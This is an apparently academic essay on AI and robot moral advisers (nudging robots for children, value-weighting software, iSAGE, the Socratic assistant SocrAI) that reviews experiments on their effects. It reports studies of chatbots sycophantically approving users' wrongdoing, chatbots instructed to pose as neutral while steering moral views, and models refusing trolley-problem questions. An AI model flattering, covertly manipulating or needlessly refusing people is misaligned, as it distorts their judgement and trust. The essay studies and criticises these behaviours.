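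The objection is less convincing if the user has chosen the values. An adult might buy Klincewicz's robot because he wants to become a Stoic. The designer wrote the prompts, but the aim is the buyer's own, just as a man who joins a monastery chooses to live by a rule he didn't write. The same applies to someone who wants to give more to charity and asks a robot to remind her. Criteria are therefore not alien to a user merely because somebody else wrote them.

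Borenstein and Arkin describe an "opt in" design, in which the owner selects the nudges, and an "opt out" design, in which they run until she turns them off. They also consider a design with "no way out", which might suit those who think that justice for society outweighs the owner's autonomy. Only opting in gives reasonable assurance that the values are hers. An owner may leave appeals for charity on simply because she never got round to turning them off, just as an employee may stay in a pension scheme by default.

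Even users who opt in may not have consented to everything the robot does. Klincewicz thinks it an advantage that users need not be Stoics, but this weakens the argument that they agreed to its influence. Someone might buy the robot to help her sleep and gradually pick up Stoic attitudes to loss that she never chose. Choosing an aim also doesn't mean accepting every method of pursuing it. The owner who asked for charity reminders may not have agreed to a robot that times them for when she is vulnerable.

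Klincewicz particularly wants to help young people in conflict zones or juvenile detention centres, and suggests that robots could help them learn to take another person's perspective. That may be a worthwhile use, but these young people have little freedom to choose it, unlike a customer buying a Stoic trainer.

### Why children are a special case

A young child cannot choose her values before anyone starts to influence them. Parents praise a three-year-old for sharing long before she can explain why sharing is good, and schools make pupils take turns whether or not they see the point. If instilling values without consent were manipulative, nobody could bring up a child without manipulating her.

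*An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023), a proposal for checking the effects of social media and games on young users, notes that children may not yet have a clear set of values. The condition about alien criteria is therefore not much use for a small child, because nearly every idea of fairness she has met came from outside, as the robot's does.

Borenstein and Arkin report widespread agreement that nudging children is generally permissible, but it still matters who does it. They observe that a parent may sometimes offer a child a reward for behaving well, while we would usually object if a stranger did the same. The company that makes a robot is more like the stranger. Parents could lend the company some of their authority by choosing its robot, much as they do when choosing a school, but only if they know which values the robot promotes and how.

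A parent can also explain why sharing matters, notice when the child has misunderstood, and admit to having been unfair. A robot that only smiles or looks disappointed gives the child no reason to share apart from the robot's reaction. Borenstein and Arkin reasonably see an advantage in a machine that does not lose its temper as adults do, but imitating disappointment still puts emotional pressure on a child.

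She may also find the pressure hard to resist. According to the audit framework, adults can often overcome a nudge, but research indicates that children and adolescents hardly ever can. A designer therefore cannot assume that a nudge adults are free to refuse leaves a six-year-old equally free. A more reasonable test seems to be whether she can later question what she learned. A robot that gives reasons for sharing makes this easier than one that relies on her wish to please it.

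### What robots have changed in experiments

In *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to Borenstein and Arkin's smile and disappointed look. They asked 22 children aged 6 to 11 to design a bead necklace with a small humanoid robot, which an experimenter controlled remotely. After a child picked a bead, the robot reacted happily or sadly, and the child could keep the bead or swap it. Children swapped the bead in 124 of 132 trials when the robot looked sad, and kept it in 117 of 132 when the robot looked happy. The robot's face alone had about as much effect as its face and body together.

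These figures are striking, but the children may have read the robot's expression as its answer in a game about making a necklace together. There were no trials with a neutral robot, so we cannot tell how often they would have changed their minds anyway. Preferring a blue bead also isn't a matter of fairness.

*Interaction with Robots Found to Promote Prosocial Behavior in Five-Year-Olds* (2025), from the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, describes a study of generosity in 112 five-year-olds, in four groups of 28. Each child received ten stickers to divide with another person. Children shared more in front of a robot that had talked and gestured with them than other children did with no robot there. A motionless robot had no such effect, nor did one that only played back speech and movements at intervals.

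Li, Liu and Pang (2025), in *The effect of a social robot on the sharing behavior*, also counted the stickers that children gave away, but their results were different.

| Age | Robot watching | Human watching | Nobody watching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three | 3.59 | 3.11 | 1.59 |
| Five | 3.11 | 3.93 | 3.30 |

Three-year-olds gave away an average of two more stickers in front of the robot than when nobody was watching. Five-year-olds gave slightly fewer, whereas NTT found an increase at that age. Together, the two studies do not support a general claim that robots make young children more generous.

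Even NTT's positive result may not be moral improvement. By about the age of five, children try to look good when they know somebody is watching, and those who had interacted with the robot were more inclined to think it had feelings. If they shared to impress the robot, they might stop once it left the room. The experiment also suggests that children of this age are likely to believe a robot that seems disappointed really is.

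A robot can influence children by example as well. In *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior (2021)*, Peter, Kühne and Barco had 61 children aged 8 to 10 take turns with a robot in a game against a computer. After each of four rounds, the children could give away stickers. Those who saw a very generous robot gave away more than those who saw a less generous one, and thought that more children behaved generously. That belief could help sustain their generosity, much as the tax letter relied on what other taxpayers did. But a robot's generosity is not evidence about other children, so the robot may have encouraged good behaviour by giving the children a false impression of their peers.

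In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025) used a game with LEGO bricks to study trust. A child could keep her bricks or risk them. If she and the robot both took the risk, each gained two extra bricks, but if only she did, she lost hers. Before playing, she watched the robot play with another child, whom the researchers had privately told to cooperate. Among the 116 children analysed, aged 8 to 10, 81% of those who had seen the robot cooperate took the risk, compared with 36% of those who had seen it keep its bricks.

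The children evidently took account of how the robot had treated somebody else. But it makes sense to trust a partner that has cooperated before, so the difference does not show that the robot made anyone fairer. We also cannot assume that children treat each other as they treat robots. *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* (2023) found that children considered an unequal division fairer when a robot got the smaller share than when a child did, and that this gap grew with age.

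In the exploratory study *Serious Play to Encourage Socialization between Unfamiliar Children*, Lind, Paramarajah and Merritt (2025) watched 30 preschool children play in pairs with a simple LEGO robot and collected observations from 212 further play sessions. The robot helped children who didn't know each other start interacting, and they imitated each other to start playing. This is encouraging, but playing with a stranger once does not necessarily reduce children's favouritism towards their own friends.

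Reflection may matter more than the robot's expression. In an experiment with 119 participants, Wen, Kim and colleagues found that a robot's moral interventions worked only when people had a chance to reflect on them afterwards, whichever ethical framework the robot used. This favours a robot that asks questions, as Klincewicz proposes, over one that silently smiles, but it does not show that his Stoic exercises would work.

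None of these experiments measured honesty, and none tested whether a robot's smiles and disappointed looks lead children to share toys with each other. To find out whether Borenstein and Arkin's robot had changed the children, researchers would have to take it away and check some weeks later whether the children shared toys without it.

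## Advisers that apply the user's own values

Someone who buys a Stoic robot chooses a philosophy but has to accept the designer's version of it. The advisers that Lara and Deckers call auxiliary give the user more say, because she supplies the values herself. This seems to solve the problem of advice based on criteria that aren't her own.

### Weights and scores

In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed software that would monitor the user and her surroundings, alert her when something morally important came up, advise her, and track what she did. For example, it might warn her that she had slept badly, because tired people are more likely to judge by overall benefit alone. They argued that the software would suit people who disagree about morality and would increase the user's autonomy by helping her overcome her psychological limitations.

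Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, criticises the proposal and quotes a description of how it would produce advice. The user sees a long list of values, such as helping others, not harming them, fairness, legality, family and keeping promises, and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. The software then scores every action open to her on every value, from 1 (fully upholds it) to −1 (fully compromises it). It uses the weights to increase or reduce these scores, most simply by multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results.

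Take the user whose colleague pads his expense claims. Suppose she cares most about fairness and about half as much about legality and not harming others. With invented scores, the calculation might look like this:

| Value | Weight | Report him now | Talk to him first | Say nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fairness | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Legality | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Not harming others | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
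| **Weighted total** | | **0.4** | **0.8** | **−0.9** |

The software would advise her to talk to him first, mainly because that gives him a chance to explain himself.

She chose the weights, but the software supplied the scores, and it took fairness to mean a fair hearing for the accused. Fairness could just as well mean fairness to the staff who claim only what they spend. Reporting him might then score 0.8 and talking to him 0.2, making the totals 1.0 for reporting and 0.2 for talking. The software would recommend reporting him, although she had not changed her mind about anything. Whoever decides what counts as fair can steer her, and she may not notice if she sees only her own weights and a recommendation.

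Klincewicz objects that such advice will not help people whose values have gone wrong. He imagines John, a white American who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does nothing. John gives fairness and benevolence the maximum weight, so the software advises him to report the officer. He ignores the advice because he grew up among racists and thinks Chinese people do not count in such situations. If the software lowered the weights to match his behaviour, he would protest that he cares about both values a great deal.

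Savulescu and Maslen's software would adjust the weights to reflect what the user does. That seems risky even for someone with better values than John's. A woman who keeps breaking promises may have stopped caring about them, or she may still care but lack willpower. If the software treats both cases as a change of values, it will give less weight to keeping promises each time she breaks one.

Klincewicz would prefer a machine that argues with John from moral theories such as Kant's. He hopes to take advantage of the "sometimes undue trust" people place in automated systems, so that John might accept an argument from a computer that he would reject from a person. Such a machine might well do more for the victims of abuse. But if John accepts even a good argument because he trusts computers too much, the influence comes close to manipulation.

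### An ideal observer with the user's principles

The philosopher Roderick Firth held that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as with approval. This observer knows all non-moral facts and can keep them all in mind at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise like a normal person. Critics replied that no such person exists. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) suggests that software could come closer to this ideal than people do, because it can process far more information and emotions do not distort its judgement.

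Unlike Firth's observer, which does not depend on anyone's personal principles, their adviser applies the user's own. Its "you ought to do this" is short for "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". A user who had no worked-out principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the software would derive rules from her answers. It could also rank all her options by how well they met her standards.

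The user could also choose a version that experts have prepared. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that some people want to be good Catholics but do not know which principles to apply in which circumstances. Catholic experts could supply the criteria, and a utilitarian philosopher could do the same for utilitarians. In the expenses case, the Catholic experts might include the instruction in Matthew's Gospel to raise a wrong with the person privately before involving anyone else. The user would again get the advice to talk to her colleague first, but this time she would not have weighed anything herself.

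These criteria are consistent with the values of someone who wants the Church to guide her. But Catholics disagree about many moral questions, and she may not know which of those questions the experts have decided for her.

Giubilini and Savulescu recognise that such an adviser would work equally well for a saint and a psychopath. They therefore want experts to build in "moral filters" so that no version would recommend, for instance, killing or stealing. They accept that either could be right in rare cases, such as stealing to save someone from starvation, and think people would have to handle those cases without the adviser. The filters would stop a user from planning a murder, but they would do little about John, whose settings are already morally sound.

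They also expect the adviser to make people think. A utilitarian might learn from it that her principles require her to give away most of her income. She could decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism asks too much and look for another theory. In either case she would be adjusting her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together, a process philosophers call seeking reflective equilibrium.

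However, Giubilini and Savulescu want the adviser to do more than reflect its user's beliefs. They call the relativist version "a practical first step towards non-relativism" and hope that it would eventually suggest other values and perhaps act as a persuader. That might be good for John, but a user who signed up for help applying her own values has not obviously agreed to let the software change them.

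### A model of the user's past

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues object that earlier designs, including Giubilini and Savulescu's own, treat a person's morality as static. A user can update her settings, but until she does, the software bases its advice on the values she had when she last set them. She may also not know which values to enter, because people form their values partly by making choices. Someone who cares about both her carbon footprint and her family, who live a long flight away, may not know which matters more to her until she has to decide whether to visit them.

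Their alternative is iSAGE, a hypothetical language model with extra training on material the user selects. This could include her reflections on ethics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires and conversations about moral dilemmas, and perhaps records of her behaviour. When she asked for advice, it would describe which values someone with her record of writing and choices tends to put first, and what that person would therefore probably decide. It would also give its reasons and degree of confidence, so that she could judge whether the description fitted her.

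In the main example of how iSAGE would work, a user named Alex cares deeply about her family but has a new job with long hours and a lot of travel. iSAGE has access to her calendar and email. It points out that she is visiting her parents less often and suggests arranging video calls before her next trips. It also tells her that, over the past year, career and success have become more important to her relative to family and loyalty. Alex can then consider whether this is the sort of person she wants to become.

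This partly answers the objection. iSAGE would follow changes that Alex had not reported or even noticed, and leave her to decide whether they were for the better. But her calendar does not show why she visits her parents less. She may have come to care more about her career, or she may miss them while her employer sends her away every other week. If the software describes the drop in visits as a change in her values, she may come to believe it. Giubilini and colleagues themselves mention the worry that such a system could produce self-fulfilling prophecies.

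Predicting what someone would do is also different from advising her on what she should do. Suppose the user with the dishonest colleague has twice kept quiet about similar cases. iSAGE might correctly infer that a person like her puts loyalty before rules and would say nothing, but she may be asking because she regrets her earlier silence.

iSAGE might help with that too, since it would point out conflicts between what its user says and what she does. Giubilini and colleagues call this a "moral mirror". They admit that it could discourage people, as when an environmentalist sees how far she has fallen short and gives up the cause altogether. They also admit that nobody had tested language models for this kind of personal moral guidance. The evidence they cite is indirect. In one study, models that inferred people's preferences from descriptions of them were right more than 80% of the time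 when they were confident.

### A right answer and little learning

Even if one of these advisers always gives the user the answer that best fits her values, she may learn very little and need the software again for her next moral problem, such as a friend copying an essay.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks such a user might even get worse. As Landes and colleagues present her argument, acting well requires people to notice what matters in a situation and interpret it correctly, which they learn to do only through practice. If software solves their moral problems for them, they practise less, and both the skill and the motivation weaken, a process called moral deskilling. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation lose some of their sense of direction in a similar way, but they can reasonably decide that they have better things to learn than map reading. Vallor does not think we can give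 up moral skills in the same way, since they are valuable in themselves. We would be "diminished as creatures" if we could not act justly or compassionately without a machine.

The evidence here concerns navigation, and it is unclear how far it applies to moral judgement. The risk of deskilling depends largely on what the user delegates. Many of Giubilini and Savulescu's examples are about facts, such as which bin goes to an efficient recycling plant or which restaurant buys its meat from humane farms. Someone who looks these up loses no practice in moral judgement and may act on her values more often. Deskilling is a more serious worry when the software weighs fairness against harm, as it did in the expenses case.

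A user who accepts the adviser's weighing of her values without understanding it is deferring morally, even though the values are hers. Landes and colleagues draw on several philosophers who object to such deference. Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is wrong lets people deal with new cases, which those who have only been told it is wrong often cannot do. Robert Howell accepts that someone can act rightly on another person's word, but thinks relying on it stops her from developing virtue of her own. Iskra Fileva argues that we owe it to our community to use our own moral judgement. Someone who always defers leaves the thinking to others and will not catch the authority's mistakes.

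People may be more likely to defer to personalised advice. They tend to think their own moral values are better than everyone else's, as Landes and colleagues point out, so they may readily trust a machine that applies those values. They may also feel that their moral work is done once they have set up the machine.

Landes and colleagues distinguish between authority machines, which aim to get users to follow their advice, and inspiration machines, which help users make up their own minds. An inspiration machine can make claims as well as ask questions. Telling a diner that she should have the steak because it will give her the most pleasure might get her thinking about whether pleasure is a good enough reason, whereas the question "Are you *sure* you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is really a verdict. The difference depends on whether she treats the output as something to examine.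 A designer can encourage this but cannot guarantee it, and the user also has to respect the machine enough to think about what it says.

Landes and colleagues prefer the Socratic assistant, but their distinction allows for advice that comes with reasons. An adviser that tells the user to talk to her colleague could add that he has not yet had a chance to answer the accusation. She could then check whether this was true, object that the honest staff deserve fairness too, and remember the point when her friend copies an essay. Landes and colleagues think that iSAGE, which would give reasons, could prompt reflection.

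### Whether people use the reasons

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether moral advice is more influential when it comes with an argument. Participants read a piece of advice and then judged whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge, killing him, to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people.

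The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, meaning that the researchers varied three things independently. The advice was either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. It came with an argument or without one, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". In reality ChatGPT had written all of it. The analysis covered 1,269 people, all of whom could correctly say afterwards what the advice was and who had given it. The percentages who thought it right to push the stranger were as follows:

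| Source named | Argument given | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised against it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a very large effect on participants. Adding an argument made it seem more plausible but did not make them detectably more likely to follow it. Among those who followed it, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the source as less of a moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral advisor, yet rated the same words as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma and afterwards find reasons for having taken it. They call ChatGPT a "stochastic parrot" that cannot reason. This is a poor description of current models, but the result does not depend on it, since the supposed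 moral advisor had much the same influence.

This suggests that a few sentences of argument will not stop people from deferring, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that reasons can teach. The participants judged a single dilemma that few people ever face, and could not ask the adviser anything. The experiment also measured their verdicts, but not whether they understood them. Someone can approve of pushing the stranger without being able to explain why or apply the reason to another case. To test whether the arguments had taught participants anything, the researchers would have had to give them a new dilemma without advice.

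### Advice that flatters

An adviser that works from the user's values must also be able to tell her that she is wrong. In the expenses case, it advised her to talk to her colleague first. If she is angry and would rather report him, she can raise the weight of legality to 1 and lower the weight of not harming others to 0. Reporting him then scores 1.2 and talking to him scores 1.0, so she can report him and tell herself that she followed her values.

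General-purpose chatbots often agree with people without any such adjustment, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often on average. The study also used posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models approved of the behaviour in 51% of the selected cases, all of which the forum's readers had judged to be bad behaviour. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

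Companies have since replaced many of these models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which used GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, still found flattery and agreement on average across 30 tasks. Its figures combine the two models, so they do not show how much each contributed.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such approval affects people. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined that they were in one of the forum's disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one side or the other. Across the three experiments, approval reduced people's willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28%, 21% and 10%, and made them 62%, 43% and 25% more convinced that they were in the right. When participants wrote to the other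 person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not. People nevertheless trusted the approving chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

The 10% figure comes from the most realistic experiment and equals about half a point on a seven-point scale. It may overstate the effect of flattery, because the other chatbot disapproved of what people had done, and some of the difference could come from that criticism making them more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval.

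Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Among 1,099 participants, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, so the two papers do not contradict each other, but the result suggests that the harm of a single flattering chat is easy to exaggerate.

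In a three-week study with 1,364 participants, those who regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives by the end than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were no more humble about their own opinions, and became almost as inclined to take their problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. In a separate study, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to keep using. A company that sold an honest moral adviser might therefore lose customers to a competitor that flattered them.

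Telling people about the flattery does not seem to protect them much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a version that added that this harms relationships and well-being. Both warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot. Neither reliably made people less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship, though the results don't rule out a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the chatbot instead, for example by having it ask questions that help people think through a conflict before it takes their side.

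## The Socratic assistant: questions in place of verdicts

In 2019, Lara and Deckers proposed an assistant that would question the user but never take a side. It would not apply a list of her values or a preset moral theory. A chatbot that asked questions before taking the user's side would only partly match this design. Lara developed the design in 2021 and named it SocrAI.

Lara and Deckers model the assistant on Socrates as a midwife, who has no wisdom of his own to pass on but helps other people give birth to theirs. They leave out Plato's theory that people carry hidden knowledge from earlier lives. They want the user to reach a moral judgement that holds up under hard questions.

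Teachers had already used software in a similar way. One program presented the real case of Dax Cowart, who was badly burned in an accident and wanted his doctors to stop the painful treatment that was keeping him alive. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. From time to time the program asked them whether the doctors should let him die, then showed them something that might change their answer. Its designers had to prepare this material in advance, whereas SocrAI would have to respond to whatever the user said.

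### What the assistant would ask about

One of the six functions Lara and Deckers give the assistant is to provide empirical support. Facts alone cannot prove a moral judgement, but a judgement can rest on a false belief. If a mother thinks it would be wrong to vaccinate her child because vaccines cause autism, the assistant would point out that the research does not support that link and ask her to reconsider.

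The assistant would also help users clarify their concepts. Words such as "death", "guilt" and "person" carry moral assumptions, so two people can argue about abortion without noticing that they mean different things by "person". Drawing on dictionaries, records of how people use words and the advice of ethicists, it would tell the user about other meanings and ask which one she has in mind.

To help with argumentative logic, the assistant would check whether the user's conclusion follows from her reasons, either by setting out the argument formally or by comparing it with common fallacies. It would also look for conflicts between her judgements. Lara and Deckers imagine someone who defends one action because it makes everyone happiest and another because it respects people, whatever the consequences. The assistant would ask this person for a further principle that reconciles the two.

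A valid argument can still lead to an absurd conclusion, so the assistant would also check whether the user's view is ethically plausible. It would tell her what the main ethical theories imply about her problem, and whether her view departs from common sense or the law. A departure may be a reason to think again, but it does not show that she is wrong.

The fifth function is to make the user aware of her own limits. Like Savulescu and Maslen's software, the assistant would monitor her body and surroundings, and warn her if hunger, exhaustion, drugs, heat or noise might be affecting her judgement. The last function is to help her carry out her decision once she has made it. It is modelled on medical software that compares a patient's symptoms and history with large databases and suggests a diagnosis and treatment. This function involves advice, but only about how to do what she has already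 decided to do.

In 2021 Lara proposed that the assistant also use virtual reality to train cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what another person thinks and feels. He distinguishes it from compassion, because someone can understand another person's pain without wanting to relieve it. Wearing a headset, a user would take someone else's position in a virtual body that moved as she moved. Lara suggests that the body should represent a role rather than a particular personality, to avoid bias. The user with the dishonest colleague might spend ten minutes as an employee whose manager has asked him to explain his receipts.

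### A conversation about expense claims

The following invented conversation illustrates how the functions might work together. The user begins by saying that her colleague is a thief and that she will report him in the morning.

The assistant asks what makes her think his claims were false (*empirical support*). She says she has seen receipts for two taxi rides on a day when he never left the office. It then asks what she means by a thief, and whether the word would fit a man who had written down the wrong date (*conceptual clarity*). She says no, because a thief takes money on purpose, and admits she does not know whether he did.

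The assistant then reminds her that she once excused another colleague for claiming a private lunch, and asks how this case differs (*argumentative logic*). She replies that the lunch cost ten pounds and the taxis ninety. It tells her that many people would speak to a colleague before reporting him, and asks whether she has a reason not to (*ethical plausibility*). She worries that he would talk his way out of it. It asks how the accusation would seem to him if he had mixed up his receipts (*cognitive empathy*). She supposes he would feel ambushed.

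It is nearly midnight, and she slept four hours the night before. The assistant asks whether she has to decide now (*awareness of limits*), and she agrees to sleep on it. In the morning she says she will ask him about the receipts and report him if he cannot explain them. The assistant asks where she could talk to him without anyone overhearing (*carrying out the decision*), and she decides to take him out to lunch.

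### How questions could increase autonomy

Lara uses "autonomy" to mean self-determination. A person has it if she identifies with her values after thinking about them, and has enough confidence and self-control to act on them. He expects SocrAI to increase autonomy through training, participation and neutrality.

The training is supposed to make the assistant unnecessary. After answering the same kinds of question many times, users should begin to ask themselves those questions, just as people who have learned to convert percentages no longer need the leaflet. Lara suggests that users could also practise on new cases in educational video games. If the training worked, SocrAI would be a boost, and users could apply what they had learned to defend conclusions its designers disliked.

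Some of the training might be less open than its questions make it seem. Lara would let the assistant learn from experience which methods work. He sees no problem if it discovers that people become more precise when it leaves their mistakes uncorrected and follows the argument to the end. Good teachers do this too. But a user who doesn't know about the method may at first take the assistant's silence for agreement.

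Participation matters because the user has to give her own answer and then defend or revise it. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* therefore treats the Socratic assistant as an aid to a person's moral development, not a substitute for it.

Many people dislike being questioned. Lara (2021) notes that Plato's Euthyphro, puzzled by Socrates' questions, suddenly says he is in a hurry and leaves. Lara hopes that users will be more patient if they see the assistant as a midwife rather than an opponent with a doctrine to teach. But he concedes that only people who share Socrates' belief that an unexamined life is not worth living will be willing to take part. These are probably not the people who need the assistant most, and others can easily get approval from a flattering chatbot instead.

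Berber thinks Socratic assistants respect autonomy and should improve moral skills, but doubts that they would change much, because they would be slow and many users would lack the persistence to continue. Someone who had to decide by morning might finish the conversation with more doubts and no decision. Berber points out that people turned to drugs and software because ordinary moral education seemed too slow, and the Socratic assistant is a form of moral education.

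### A machine instead of a human Socrates

If the method is moral education, a human teacher could use it, but Lara thinks a machine would do it better in most respects. It can search more information, monitor the user's physical condition, and talk to her at any hour and in almost any language. He expected the machine to be expensive at first, but thought its price would fall or governments could subsidise it.

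He admitted that a human teacher was far better at conversation. Virtual assistants missed nuances and implied meanings, which made talking to them "very slow and, at times, ineffective". The most promising systems he cited were IBM's Project Debater, which debated people on set topics, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He wrote that it remained to be seen whether machines could catch up.

They have caught up enough that this objection no longer holds. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a chatbot that helps students revise their essays by asking one question at a time. Each question must connect with what the student has just written, and the chatbot must not supply the essay's content. *SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025) describes a tutor for computer science students that limits how often they can use it each day and requires them to reflect on what they learn. Within two to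 three weeks, students went from making vague requests for help to breaking problems down themselves, and more than 75% wrote substantial reflections. Neither system teaches ethics, but they show that engineers can now build a machine that questions people instead of answering for them. As late as January 2023, the philosopher Jon Rueda said in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* that nobody had developed SocrAI commercially, though some companies had contacted Lara about it.

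Lara also expects a machine to be more neutral than a teacher, because it has no feelings to bias it. But he worries that users could become attached to the assistant, which would make them dependent and easy to manipulate, so he wants it to have no human or animal form and not to imitate their emotions. This reverses part of the original proposal, in which Lara and Deckers had suggested that people would trust an assistant more if its personality and language resembled their own. Given the experiments on flattery, Lara's later view seems wiser.

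The fluency that removed his technical doubt has made this emotional distance harder to keep. A slow, clumsy program reminds users that they are talking to a machine, but a current chatbot can sound like a friend even without a face. Emotional distance also has drawbacks. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) found that people in group discussions reasoned somewhat better about moral questions with a supportive AI teammate than without one, while a contrarian teammate made no difference. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) recommends a Socratic manner only when users ask to explore their values, partly because it can seem emotionally distant. Lara replies that people get used to dealing with machines, as they did with online shopping, and that violent, irritable or shy people may find a machine easier to deal with than a teacher.

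### Whether the questions are neutral

SocrAI is supposed to be procedurally neutral, holding users to standards of good reasoning without favouring any moral conclusion. Lara takes much of this idea from Schaefer and Savulescu's *Procedural Moral Enhancement* (2016). They wanted to improve how people such as judges, jurors and members of ethics committees reach moral judgements, so that those judgements would be more reliable.

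One worry is that someone could pass all these tests and still hold terrible views, so that the assistant would have produced a skilful debater, closer to the sophists than to Socrates. Lara answers that the tests are stricter than they look. Many widely accepted moral positions depend on false beliefs, vague concepts or contradictions, and the assistant would give people reason to abandon them. Several incompatible positions would still pass the tests, and the assistant would not choose among them. Lara accepts this because he thinks people can choose their values autonomously only if more than one choice is acceptable.

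The answer works well for John, the man who values fairness but ignores a police officer's abuse of a Chinese person. SocrAI would ask him why fairness does not cover this victim, and he would struggle to find a reason that was not false or arbitrary.

A consistent egoist is a harder case. Suppose a man believes that people should care only about themselves, gets his facts right and accepts that others may treat him accordingly. Questions about facts, definitions and logic will not show that he is mistaken. Lara could still object, because in his view a value counts as moral only if it can be justified from an impersonal point of view that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. Many philosophers would agree, but to meet this requirement the egoist would have to do much more than avoid contradictions.

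Cognitive empathy also involves moral choices, even if it leaves out compassion. If a user is wondering whether to eat pork, someone has to decide whether the headset will show her the farmer's day or the pig's. In a conversation about abortion, the choice of perspectives could imply an answer to her question. Lara goes further in a footnote, where he wants SocrAI to point out errors that come from an "excessively materialistic and self-centred outlook", as the Stoics did. That may be good advice, but it criticises the user's values rather than her logic.

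Even consistency is less neutral than it sounds. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, point out that killing in self-defence breaks the rule against killing, yet we judge it differently from killing for gain. Rosa Parks broke the law when she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Alabama in 1955, and anger at injustice helped drive the movement that followed. Even if consistency only requires people to treat similar cases alike, as a defender of SocrAI can say, somebody has to judge which similarities matter, and moral disagreements are often about that judgement.

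Some of the questions that Lara and Deckers suggest contain verdicts. "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" implies that the user has contradicted herself. "Do you know that this is not a common value?" is more troubling, because an opponent of slavery could often have heard it in a society that accepted slavery. Lara and Deckers argue that moral progress depends on people who dissent. The question need not silence a dissenter, but it confronts her with a challenge that people who agree with the majority never face.

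In 2021 Lara imagined that engineers would write the standards of reasoning into the assistant. Anyone building it today would probably start from a language model, which already has moral leanings. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on the trolley problem, in which a bystander can save several people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one. All four tended to give the utilitarian answer when asked whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible. GPT-4o refused more often when asked "Should I?" instead, which had made it look less utilitarian in earlier research. The models' answers about pushing someone off a bridge were more mixed, and some models often refused to answer.

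These leanings seem to come partly from the text that models learn from. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found moral biases in models even before developers trained them to behave well. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), training mostly on English text can skew a model towards Western values. A model that readily identifies consequences may be more likely to ask about them than about a broken promise, though these findings do not prove that a model's questions would lean the same way as its answers.

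Designers can also use questions to steer people deliberately. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" while using questions and comparisons to shift people's judgements. The chatbots in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) had openly different moral theories to apply.

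Even without such instructions, the invented conversation about the expense claims was not neutral. The assistant's questions were all reasonable, but most of them favoured talking to the colleague over lunch. It asked how the accusation would seem to him, but never how his conduct affected the staff who claimed honestly. It suggested an innocent explanation for the receipts, but never mentioned that a warning might give him time to hide the evidence.

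Lara and Deckers' account gives little help in choosing between such questions. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that they never specify what kind of moral reasoning the assistant should follow. Designers could partly address this by testing the assistant on users with opposite views. If it questioned the woman who wanted to report her colleague much harder than a user who wanted to protect him, they would know that something was wrong. They would still have to decide what counts as questioning both users equally hard.

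### Several mentors who take sides

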